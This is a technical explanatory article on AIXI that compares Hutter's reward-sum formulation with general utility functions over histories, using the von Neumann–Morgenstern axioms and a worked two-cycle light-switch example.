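# Utility functions and reward signals in AIXI

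## AIXI and the question of rewards or utilities

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. After each action it receives information and a numerical reward, and it chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI, but the model describes precisely how an agent would act if it learned from experience by one very general rule and had no limit on computation.

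Rewards are one way to give an agent a goal. Decision theorists more often use a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For an agent like AIXI, an outcome can be its entire history of actions and perceptions. The sum of the rewards in that history is a special kind of utility function. This raises the questions of what Hutter's choice of rewards contributes to the model and how much of AIXI would remain without it.

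### The agent and its environment

In each cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to its environment, which sends back a percept $e_k$. In Hutter's (2012) *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an action might be a limb movement, and each percept consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. The reward may be zero nearly all the time. In chess, for example, it could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 on every move before the end.

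The history is the sequence of actions and percepts exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) lets both depend on the whole history. Much of reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from rewards, assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next (the Markov property), but AIXI does not. For example, an environment can contain a door that opens only if the agent pressed a certain button a thousand cycles ago.

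A small example illustrates these terms. Suppose an agent lives for two cycles. In each cycle it can press a switch or leave it alone, and it then sees light (1) or dark (0). It therefore sees one of four percept sequences: 11, 10, 01 or 00. Call this the light example. With two actions and two percepts in each cycle, there are sixteen possible complete histories. An agent that does not randomise can behave in eight ways, because it chooses a first action and then a second action for each of the two possible first percepts.

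There are already more environments than behaviours. In one environment the switch works, so pressing it gives light and leaving it alone gives dark. In another the bulb burns out after one use, so pressing in the second cycle gives light only if the first cycle was dark, and the same action has different results after different histories. There are 64 environments without randomness, since the first percept can depend on the first action in four ways, and for each of these the second percept can depend on both actions in sixteen ways.

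### Believing in every program at once

An agent that knew its environment could find the best policy by going through the possibilities. AIXI does not know its environment, so it needs a belief about which one it is in. For this belief, Hutter uses the universal mixture, written ξ, which is based on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Each hypothesis in the mixture is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts as output. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. To find how much belief AIXI places in a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, one adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce exactly those percepts:

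$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_m) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Hutter credits the idea partly to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and partly to Ockham, who would choose the simplest. The programs are deterministic, but together they also cover noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

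Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the same kind of belief as a weighted sum of environments, $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, where $\nu$ runs over the whole class and $w_\nu$ is the weight of each. In this form one can read off the property that makes ξ attractive. Whatever probability an environment $\nu$ gives to a sequence of percepts, ξ gives it at least $w_\nu$ times as much. So if the true environment is somewhere in the class, AIXI never treats as impossible anything that can really happen. (Some programs in the class stop producing output at some point, and for that reason the probabilities that ξ gives to the next percept may sum to less than one.)

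### The formula for AIXI's actions

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\big]\;\xi(e_1\ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_m)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the weight of a complete possible life, in which the cycles before $k$ contain what has actually happened. Any program that would have produced different percepts in those cycles contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating such programs, and the remaining programs keep their weights. The bracket is the reward still to come in that life. It leaves out rewards from before cycle $k$ because the agent already has them and no action can change them.

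Each sum $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the action with the best average. The two alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses again, so its plan for cycle $k+1$ can depend on the percept it receives in cycle $k$. Hutter compares this with minimax search in games, where a player's best move depends on the replies that could follow it. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. In the next cycle, the agent repeats the calculation with the new percept included.

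The light example can be worked out by hand if we pretend that only two programs exist. The first is three bits long, has a weight of 1/8, and gives light for pressing and dark for leaving. The second is four bits long, has a weight of 1/16, and reverses these outcomes. Light carries a reward of 1 and dark a reward of 0.

Suppose that the agent presses first. If it sees light, the switch works, it presses again, and it collects 2. If it sees dark, the wires are crossed, it leaves the switch alone in the second cycle, and it collects 1. The weighted total is 2 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/16 = 5/16. If it leaves the switch alone first, it learns just as much, but now the longer program is the one that pays 2 and the shorter one pays 1, which makes 1 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/16 = 4/16. So it presses. (The weights do not sum to one, but dividing both totals by the same number would not change which is larger.)

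### A model that no computer can run

When the real mixture replaces the two programs, no computer can do the calculation, because there is no general way to tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Hutter calls AIXI only "limit-computable", which means that a program could print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could ever be sure that it had settled. He therefore calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Approximations exist, and one learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

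*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out an oddity in this arrangement. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so the agent has more computational power than the world it reasons about. It is outside that world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Real agents are part of their worlds, so conclusions about AIXI do not automatically apply to them.

People use the model anyway, much as physicists use frictionless planes. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer powerful enough to play perfectly by checking every combination of moves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and uses it to give some formal grounding to a discussion of systems beyond human level. For such uses, the agent's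 goals and how it acquires them matter a good deal.

### Two ways to state a goal

For simplicity, the calculation for the light example assumed that the agent knew from the outset that light gives a reward of 1 and dark a reward of 0. In Hutter's full model, the agent is designed to collect reward and can recognise it when it arrives, but has to learn what produces it. The reward is part of the percept, so every program in the mixture predicts rewards as well as observations. Some programs predict reward for light, others for dark, and others for pressing the switch three times in a row. AIXI has to find out which of them is right in the same way that it finds out how the switch works.

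A utility function leaves nothing of this kind to learn. A designer gives the agent, before the first cycle, a function $u$ that assigns a number to each whole history. In the light example $u$ might consist of four numbers, one each for 11, 10, 01 and 00, or of sixteen if the agent's own actions are to count too. What the agent still has to learn is how to bring about the histories that score well. Its formula looks almost the same as before:

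$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\; u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\;\xi(e_1\ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_m)$$

Only the bracket has changed. With $u(11)=2$, $u(10)=u(01)=1$ and $u(00)=0$, the formula gives exactly the results of the calculation above, but other values may give different results. Under a reward sum, the value of seeing light in the second cycle is the same whatever happened in the first, whereas under a general $u$ it can depend on the first cycle, so the agent cannot simply drop the past from the formula.

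One can therefore think of reward as a kind of locality condition on utility. The value of each moment depends only on that moment's percept, and the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. In the light example, this leaves two numbers to choose, one for light and one for dark, whereas a utility function over percept sequences has four. The condition restricts how the agent scores its percepts, but not how the environment produces them. For example, a chess program that gives +1 at the end of a game bases that reward on the entire game, even though it sends the reward as one number in one percept.

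Hutter begins from the claim that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. But he thinks that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. He chose rewards because of this difficulty, not because he thought poorly of utility functions. With rewards, the goal reaches the agent through its percepts, so an agent that can learn any environment can learn its goal as well.

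Another reason he gives concerns who is in charge. Without rewards, his agent and environment are symmetric, since each is a machine that reads the other's output. The reward breaks this symmetry. He writes that humans will eventually be (part of) the environment, and that they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round".

Eighteen years later, Wyeth and Hutter argued for utility functions instead. They point out that a reward-maximising AIXI leaves out most of the agents that decision theory describes, and that to align AI systems with human aims, one may want a utility function that the user can specify. They also observe that the choice of rewards reflected the promise of reinforcement learning at the time, whereas leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict text. The last point seems the weakest of the three, since a system that learns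 by predicting text does not obviously have a utility function over histories either.

### What "necessary" could mean

The argument for dropping rewards altogether starts with an agent whose belief is ξ. To act, the agent also needs preferences, and it is natural to require that they be coherent. If the preferences extend to lotteries over histories and obey four axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem gives a utility function over histories. Belief and utility together determine what the agent does. Hutter further assumes that the utility takes the form of a reward signal. This assumption makes the model easier to write down, but on this view the model is just as useful without it.

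This is plausible, but "the model does not need rewards" can mean at least five different things, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be true.

It can mean that one can define the agent without rewards. For a finite lifetime this is clearly right, since the formula needs some number at the end of every possible life, regardless of where that number comes from. Hutter counts completeness among AIXI's merits, meaning that the agent's behaviour follows once one fixes the sets of actions and percepts, the universal machine and the lifetime. But if a utility function $u$ replaces the rewards, one must also choose $u$, which is a large choice. AIXI then becomes a family of agents, one for each utility function.

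A best policy must exist if actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, because there are then only finitely many policies to compare. This argument fails for an agent that lives forever, and the sum of its rewards may also have no limit. Hutter gives this second problem as his main reason for starting with a finite lifetime. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, meaning one that depends less and less on events further in the future.

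No computer can run AIXI, but some uncomputable agents are easier to approximate than others, and the choice of goal can affect how hard the approximation is. Adding up rewards that have already arrived is trivial, whereas the basic definition of a utility function allows any assignment of numbers to histories, including one that no program could calculate.

An agent that receives a stream of rewards keeps learning what its teachers want, including things they could not have written down beforehand. An agent with a utility function does not need this stream because its designers have already specified what it should value. If Hutter was right that we usually do not know the utility function in advance, dropping rewards only moves the difficulty from the agent to the designers.

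The fifth meaning concerns what the model lets us conclude about behaviour. Someone who knows $u$ can in principle derive every action from the formula, and someone who sees the actions can rule out some candidates for $u$. But if any utility function is allowed, it seems that some choice of $u$ will justify any sequence of actions, so we can predict very little about an agent if we know only that it maximises expected utility. A restriction on $u$ may therefore be useful for prediction even if the agent can be defined without one. The reward sum is one of many possible restrictions.

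## From a preference ordering over histories to a utility function

AIXI's formula multiplies the utility of each history by its probability and adds up the results, so the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. A ranking of histories from best to worst gives only the order. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive suitable utilities from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes (here, whole histories).

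Any agent that is unsure about its environment has to choose between lotteries. In the light example, the weights of the two programs correspond to probabilities of 2/3 for a working switch and 1/3 for crossed wires. If the agent presses first and then does whatever will give light, its plan is a lottery that yields 11 with probability 2/3 and 01 with probability 1/3. If it leaves the switch alone first, the two probabilities are swapped.

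### The axioms and the theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the VNM theorem for lotteries over finite histories. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ if it is indifferent. The mixture $pA+(1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both).
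- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C \succsim pB+(1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA+(1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1.

Completeness allows the agent to be indifferent but not to lack an opinion. Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle. For independence, imagine an agent that prefers 10 to 01 and must choose between two coins. Either coin gives 00 on tails, while on heads one gives 10 and the other 01. Since tails has the same result in both cases, the agent should prefer the coin that offers 10, however likely tails may be. Bowling and colleagues note that people once found this axiom implausible and doubted the theorem because of it. The continuity axiom means that no outcome is so good or so bad that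 a small enough probability cannot balance it. (It has nothing to do with continuous utility functions, which concern the far future.)

The theorem states that preferences obey these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_h A(h)\,u(h)\;\ge\;\sum_h B(h)\,u(h),$$

where $A(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ in lottery $A$. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function that represents the same preferences has the form $au+b$ with $a>0$. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as warm as another, but both scales agree on whether Monday's rise in temperature was twice as large as Tuesday's.

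According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), rescaling the rewards in this way leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment's probabilities sum to one, but the probabilities in AIXI's universal mixture ξ may sum to less than one. If one plan leaves more probability unassigned than another, adding the same constant to every utility raises that plan's expected utility by less, and this may change which plan is best.

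### Building the numbers

Suppose the agent ranks the four percept sequences of the light example in the order 11, 10, 01, 00, from best to worst. The zero and the unit are free choices, so one can set $u(11)=1$ and $u(00)=0$.

We can place 10 on this scale by offering the agent a choice between 10 for certain and a lottery that gives 11 with probability $p$ and 00 otherwise. The agent takes the lottery at $p=1$ and 10 at $p=0$. By the continuity axiom, there is a probability in between at which it is indifferent. If this probability is 0.6, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so $u(10)=0.6$. Similarly, if the agent is indifferent between 01 and a lottery that gives 11 with probability 0.4 and 00 otherwise, then $u(01)=0.4$.

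The answers to these two questions determine every other comparison. For example, in a lottery that gives 10 or 01 with equal probability, one can by independence replace 10 with its equivalent, a 0.6 chance of 11 and otherwise 00, and 01 with a 0.4 chance of 11 and otherwise 00. The result is a 0.5 chance of 11 and otherwise 00. Any lottery over the four sequences reduces in the same way to a single chance of 11, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

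The ranking alone would not have been enough to determine the agent's preferences over lotteries. A lottery with an even chance of 11 or 00 has expected utility 0.5, so an agent with $u(10)=0.6$ prefers 10 for certain. A second agent with $u(10)=0.45$ and the same other values ranks the four sequences in the same order but prefers the lottery.

The difference can affect the first action. Suppose the agent considers only two programs of equal length, and therefore equal probability. Under both, leaving the switch alone in the first cycle leads to light and then dark, whatever the agent does next. Pressing it first leads to light twice under one program and dark twice under the other. The agent with $u(10)=0.6$ leaves the switch alone and the agent with $u(10)=0.45$ presses it, so the ranking they share is not enough to predict either choice.

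*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, cites the VNM theorem as the reason why an agent should maximise its expected sum of rewards. But the theorem supports maximising the expectation of some function of the history, and this function need not be the reward sum. For example, if each light gives a reward of 1, then 10 for certain and an even chance of 11 or 00 both have an expected reward sum of 1, so an agent that maximises this sum is indifferent between them. The agents in the last two paragraphs are not indifferent, yet they can satisfy all four axioms. The argument in *AIXIjs* holds if the designer has already chosen the rewards so that their sum equals the agent's VNM utility.

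### Backward induction without rewards

A utility function lets us separate what the agent wants from what it believes. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories without mentioning any environment, and the environment then limits which lotteries over histories the agent can bring about. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) count this separation among the advantages of expected utility theory, especially when the environment is complex or unknown. They also point out that utilities let us compare suboptimal policies.

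For AIXI, the separation lets one keep ξ unchanged and assign a single number to each possible complete history. A forum post, *universal agents and utility functions*, proposed replacing the reward system in this way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already defined a general agent with a belief over programs and a utility function on histories. AIXI is the special case with the universal belief and a utility derived from reward.

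The best action then follows by backward induction, which means working from the last cycle to the first. Let $h_k=a_1e_1\ldots a_ke_k$ be the history after $k$ cycles and $m$ the last cycle. The value $V$ of a history is

$$V(h_m)=u(h_m),$$

$$V(h_{k-1})=\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\xi(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)\;V(h_{k-1}a_ke_k).$$

The value of a complete history is its utility. The averages and maxima are the same as in AIXI's formula, but here the result for each cycle becomes the input for the cycle before it.

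In the light example with the working switch and the crossed wires, if the agent presses first and sees light, the switch works. It can then choose between 11 and 10, so this history is worth 1. If it presses and sees dark, the wires are crossed. It can then choose between 01 and 00, so this history is worth 0.4. Pressing first is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8. Leaving the switch alone first is worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent presses.

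The recursion uses probabilities for the next percept given the past, while AIXI's original formula uses the weight of a whole life. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, another forum post, points out that the two differ only by a positive constant factor, so they lead to the same action.

With rewards, the recursion would have $r_k+V(h_k)$ in place of $V(h_k)$, and $V$ would be zero at the end of a life. Backward induction works without this step-by-step addition because the agent's choice after seeing light has no effect on what it can do after seeing dark. The agent can therefore find the best continuation of each branch separately and then take the weighted average. This requires averaging utility over the possible percepts, which the independence axiom supports, but the utility of a single life need not be a sum over time.

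The utility function also doesn't make AIXI's calculation much longer. With two actions and two percepts, a life of $m$ cycles has $4^m$ complete histories, or about 1.1 trillion for twenty cycles. In a Markov environment, an agent that adds up rewards can avoid most of this work by treating all histories that end in the same state alike. AIXI usually cannot, even with rewards, because its belief depends on the entire history. In systems that people actually build, a utility function over histories can add much more work. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and describes arbitrary functions of whole trajectories as generally intractable to optimise.

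### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the odds, as it would in a game of dice. AIXI's probabilities instead express its uncertainty about the environment. The 2/3 in the light example, for instance, comes from the lengths of two programs. Applying the theorem to ξ therefore requires the further assumption that the agent treats this uncertainty the same way as known odds.

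In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between actions obey his axioms, one can derive both a probability distribution and a utility function from those preferences, without starting from known odds. But this would not give AIXI its particular belief, ξ, because an agent that is nearly certain that every switch in the world is broken can be just as consistent as one that believes ξ.

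Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the utilities are known and derive the probabilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern do the reverse. They consider contracts that pay a set amount for each possible percept, where a negative amount is a loss. The agent must be willing to accept or reject each contract, and to reject the reverse of any contract it accepts. If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either. It accepts any contract with no negative payments and refuses any contract whose payments are all negative. They prove from these conditions that there are unique probabilities $p_i$ for the percepts such that the agent accepts a contract with payments $x_i$ if $\sum_i p_i x_i$ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative.

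For example, a contract might pay the agent 1 if the light comes on and cost it $c$ if the light stays dark. If the agent accepts for every $c$ below 2 and rejects for every $c$ above 2, it assigns probability 2/3 to the light coming on, because the contract's expected value at $c = 2$ is then 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to agents whose actions affect outcomes, and then to sequences of decisions, by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

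These axioms apply to payments that are already utilities. If the payments were in dollars, the rule about multiples could fail, because someone might bet one dollar on a coin but refuse to bet a million on the same terms. So the axioms do not help anyone who wants to drop rewards but does not yet have a utility function.

The rationality axioms lead to something close to AIXI. We can treat a policy as a contract on which environment is the real one, whose value in each possible environment is the total reward the policy would earn there. Sunehag and Hutter show that, under some further conditions, a rational agent gives each environment $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$ and picks the policy with the highest weighted total $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$, where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in $\nu$. AIXI does the same with particular weights. The axioms do not select those weights, so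 a preference for short programs needs a separate justification. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) therefore treats rationality in this sense as just one of its principles.

Another of their results makes the separation of belief and preference look less clean. Suppose that an agent gives two environments a probability of 1/2 each, and that it could earn at most 10 in one and at most 1 in the other. It maximises its expected reward. Now take an agent that gives them probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11 but cares only about the fraction of the possible reward that it obtains. The two agents make the same initial decision. An observer could not tell from that decision whether the agent considers the first environment more likely or simply cares more about what happens there. (Their decisions may start to differ once they have learned something.)

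### Infinite lives and imaginary lotteries

Bowling and colleagues' version of the theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. This is enough for an agent with finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime. If the agent lives forever, there are infinitely many histories, and further problems arise.

One problem is that the expected utility may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses include every computable function and whose utility function has no upper or lower limit. Under a few assumptions, one of which the paper calls perhaps implausible, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because a program's weight halves with each extra bit, while the utilities can grow much faster than the weights shrink. Bounding the utility function avoids this problem.

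Sunehag and Hutter describe a different problem with infinitely many outcomes. A decision maker that judges contracts only by their average payment over an infinite list of outcomes would accept a contract that loses a million under each of the first thousand outcomes and pays nothing under the rest, because the average is zero. To exclude such cases, they require the decision maker's judgment of a contract to match its judgment of all sufficiently long finite portions of that contract.

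Even with a finite lifetime, the agent needs preferences about lotteries it will never face. If the switch is known to work, each of the agent's plans leads to one of the four percept sequences for certain, so it picks 11 whether $u(10)$ is 0.6 or 0.45. If histories include actions, completeness also requires a preference about a lottery in which the agent's first action is to press the switch with probability 1/2 and to leave it alone with probability 1/2. No environment can offer this lottery to an agent that does not randomise, because the agent chooses its own first action.

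Subramani and colleagues avoid such comparisons by looking only at how an objective ranks the policies available in each environment. For a single known environment, this requires much less of the agent. But AIXI does not know its environment, and a slightly different mixture of programs would give it slightly different lotteries. This seems a fair reason to want preferences that cover more than the lotteries it actually faces, though it does not show that they must cover every lottery one can write down.

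### Preferences with gaps

An agent might have no preference between two lotteries without being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues give the example of comparing justice with mercy, and note that Robert Aumann developed axioms that do not require completeness in 1962.

One way to represent such an agent is to give it several utility functions and let it prefer one lottery to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them. Suppose that it has two, with $u(10)=0.6$ in one and $u(10)=0.45$ in the other. Both rank the sequences 11, 10, 01, 00 from best to worst, so the agent does too. But 10 for certain is better than an even chance of 11 or 00 under the first function and worse under the second, so the agent has no preference between them. Raising the chance of 11 from 0.50 to 0.51 does not change this, since 0.51 still lies between 0.45 and 0.6. If the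 agent had been indifferent, this small improvement would have made it choose the lottery.

In AIXI's recursion, the $\max$ then no longer identifies a best action. The agent can discard any plan that is worse than another according to both functions, but it needs another rule to choose among the remaining plans if there are several. Something similar can happen to its beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter stress that deriving unique probabilities requires the agent to have an opinion on every contract, so if it has no opinion on some contracts, many different probability distributions may fit its preferences.

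The usual objection is that others could exploit such an agent. It might start with the 0.51 chance of 11, exchange it for a certain 10, and then exchange that for the 0.50 chance of 11. It had no preference against either exchange, but it ends up with something worse than it had at the start. This argument assumes that the agent ignores what it has given up. A policy in AIXI's setting can depend on the whole history, so the agent could refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up, which would rule out the second exchange. Completeness is therefore convenient for AIXI, but the threat of exploitation alone does not prove that it is required.

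### Outcomes that no probability can balance

The continuity axiom fails if some outcome is so bad that the agent will not accept any risk of it. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition "Safety First". If 00 is such an outcome in the light example, the method for finding $u(10)$ breaks down. The agent prefers a certain 10 to any lottery between 11 and 00 that gives 00 a nonzero probability. When that probability is zero, the lottery is simply 11, which the agent prefers to 10. No probability therefore makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and a certain 10.

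Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utility can still represent preferences that obey the other three axioms, but the utility of an outcome may have to be a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is one unsafe outcome and the axiom holds among the safe ones. In the light example, 00 can have the utility (−1, 0), while the other sequences keep their old values as second entries: (0, 1) for 11, (0, 0.6) for 10 and (0, 0.4) for 01. A lottery with a 99.9% chance of 11 and a 0.1% chance of 00 then has an expected utility of (−0.001, 0.999). The agent prefers getting 01 for certain, with utility (0, 0.4), because 0 is greater than −0.001 and the second entries matter only when the first are equal.

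A small four-step planning problem illustrates the idea. Leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of an unsafe event. From one starting point, an agent following the best policy goes left, where it is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, and the agent goes right for the reward.

Some useful results still hold without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in finite Markov environments, under a condition similar to discounting, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. An agent that maximises one quantity while keeping another within a fixed limit may lack such a policy. They attribute the difference to independence, which a fixed limit violates and lexicographic preferences satisfy. The recursion for AIXI with a finite lifetime also still holds, provided that the agent compares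 the averages lexicographically.

Such preferences are awkward to use with AIXI's belief, however, because some program in its mixture produces dark twice whatever the agent does, so 00 has a positive probability under every plan. AIXI would rank its plans by that probability first, and would consider everything else it values only when two plans made 00 equally likely. Such ties are presumably rare, since infinitely many programs contribute to these probabilities. The agent would therefore give up almost any amount of light to make 00 slightly less likely.

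Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where one goal cannot be traded for another, and that these cases may be uncommon. A designer could instead give 00 a very low but finite utility. With $u(00)=-1000$ and the other utilities unchanged, the agent would accept up to about a 0.06% risk of 00 to get 11 instead of 01.

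## Hutter's reward sum and the preferences it can represent

The VNM theorem lets a utility function give any numbers at all to the possible histories. Hutter's agent uses only utility functions of the form

$$u(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}d_k\,r(e_k),$$

where $r(e_k)$ is the reward inside percept $e_k$, and $d_k$ is a discount weight that belongs to cycle $k$ whatever happens. In AIXI's original formula every weight is 1.

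### Four restrictions in one sum

The formula restricts preferences in four ways. First, value depends only on percepts, so an action matters only through its effect on them. An agent that dislikes pressing the switch cannot subtract the effort directly, although an environment could give it a smaller reward after each press. Second, the contributions of the cycles are added together with fixed weights. Third, each contribution depends on one percept, so seeing light cannot gain extra value from having seen light in the previous cycle. Fourth, the rewards come from a finite set, because Hutter allows only finitely many percepts and every percept contains its reward.

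Addition excludes nothing by itself. Bowling and colleagues observe that any utility function becomes a sum if the reward for a new cycle $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting value. Suppose that an agent has $u(11)=1$, $u(10)=0.6$, $u(01)=0.3$ and $u(00)=0$. Let the value be 0.6 after one light and 0 after one dark. The rewards are then 0.6 for light in the first cycle and, in the second cycle, 0.4 for light after light and 0.3 for light after dark. Dark gets 0 in both cycles. The rewards add up to the right total for all four sequences, but the reward for light in the second cycle depends on the first cycle, so whoever computes it has to remember what happened then. Over a long life this can require a complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent or observer may be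 unable to compute the reward.

An environment in Hutter's model can have such a memory and send the right reward along with the light. The restriction to one percept therefore limits a designer who wants to state a goal by giving a fixed value to each thing the agent can see.

The finite set of rewards is a limitation even when the environment can base each reward on the full history. For example, each further light might be worth half as much as the one before, no matter when it comes. If all rewards have equal weight, an environment that rewards each light when it comes must give rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A finite set can't contain all of these rewards if the agent's lifetime is unlimited.

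### Hutter's reasons for using rewards

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper in which Hutter introduced AIXI, divides each input into a regular part and a "credit" and defines utility as the sum of future credits. Hutter's main reasons were that designers seldom know the goal in advance and that humans want to dictate it to the agent. He adds that the agent can still become more intelligent than its teachers and that they can learn from it too, although only the agent is forced to learn.

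In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a robot whose reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. He expects even crude teachers to be good enough, as long as their rewards tend to favor the right behavior.

These are good reasons for putting value in the percept, but they don't show that value should add up over time. In the 2000 paper, Hutter just calls it natural to regard the system with the highest total credit as the best one. He does argue that the total is better than the next credit alone. In chess, where the credit comes at the end of a game, an agent that cared only about the next credit would play very badly. An agent that maximises all future credits tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can. That is a sensible goal for a chess program, but a player who mainly wants to avoid losing twice in a row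 would get the same credits for the same games and rank some sequences of games differently than total credit would.

### When values add up over time

In the 1960s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out a test for whether an agent's utility is a sum of the utilities of an outcome's parts. The test, called additive independence, requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the possible results of each cycle taken by itself.

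In the light example, an even chance of 11 or 00 and an even chance of 10 or 01 both give a 1/2 chance of light in each cycle. The two lotteries differ only in whether the cycles match. An agent with $u(10)=0.6$ and $u(01)=0.4$ passes the test, since both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.5. If $u(01)$ is 0.3 instead, the first lottery still has an expected utility of 0.5, but the second has only 0.45. This agent prefers the lottery in which the cycles match, and no choice of rewards and fixed weights can reproduce that preference.

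With two cycles and two percepts, the test comes down to a single equation, $u(11)+u(00)=u(10)+u(01)$. When it holds, light in the second cycle adds the same amount after light as after dark. For longer lives, additive independence holds exactly when

$$u(e_1\ldots e_m)=v_1(e_1)+\cdots+v_m(e_m),$$

with a separate value function $v_k$ for each cycle.

This is a strong condition. Once the other three utilities in the light example are fixed, 0.4 is the only value of $u(01)$ that satisfies it. For a life of twenty cycles, specifying a general utility function over sequences of light and dark takes 1,048,576 values. An additive one takes only 21, one for a life in complete darkness and twenty for the amount that light adds in each cycle.

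### One reward function for every cycle

An agent can pass Fishburn's test and still have preferences that Hutter's sum cannot represent, because the functions $v_k$ may be unrelated. For example, an agent might want light in the first cycle and dark in the second, with $u(10)=1$, $u(11)=0.6$, $u(00)=0.4$ and $u(01)=0$. Both lotteries are again worth 0.5, so the agent passes the test. Light raises its utility by 0.6 in the first cycle and lowers it by 0.4 in the second, whereas Hutter's sum gives light the same reward in both cycles.

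Hutter's form requires every value function to be a positive multiple of one reward function $r$, so $v_k=d_k\,r$ up to an additive constant. The only exceptions are cycles with zero weight, which the agent does not care about. With only two percepts, it is enough that the agent prefers the same one in every cycle.

A third percept makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the light can also be dim. Dim light is worth half as much as bright light in the first cycle and nine tenths as much in the second, while dark is worth zero in both. The agent ranks the three percepts in the same order in both cycles. But given a choice between certain dim light and a gamble with a 70% chance of bright light and a 30% chance of dark, it takes the gamble in the first cycle and the dim light in the second.

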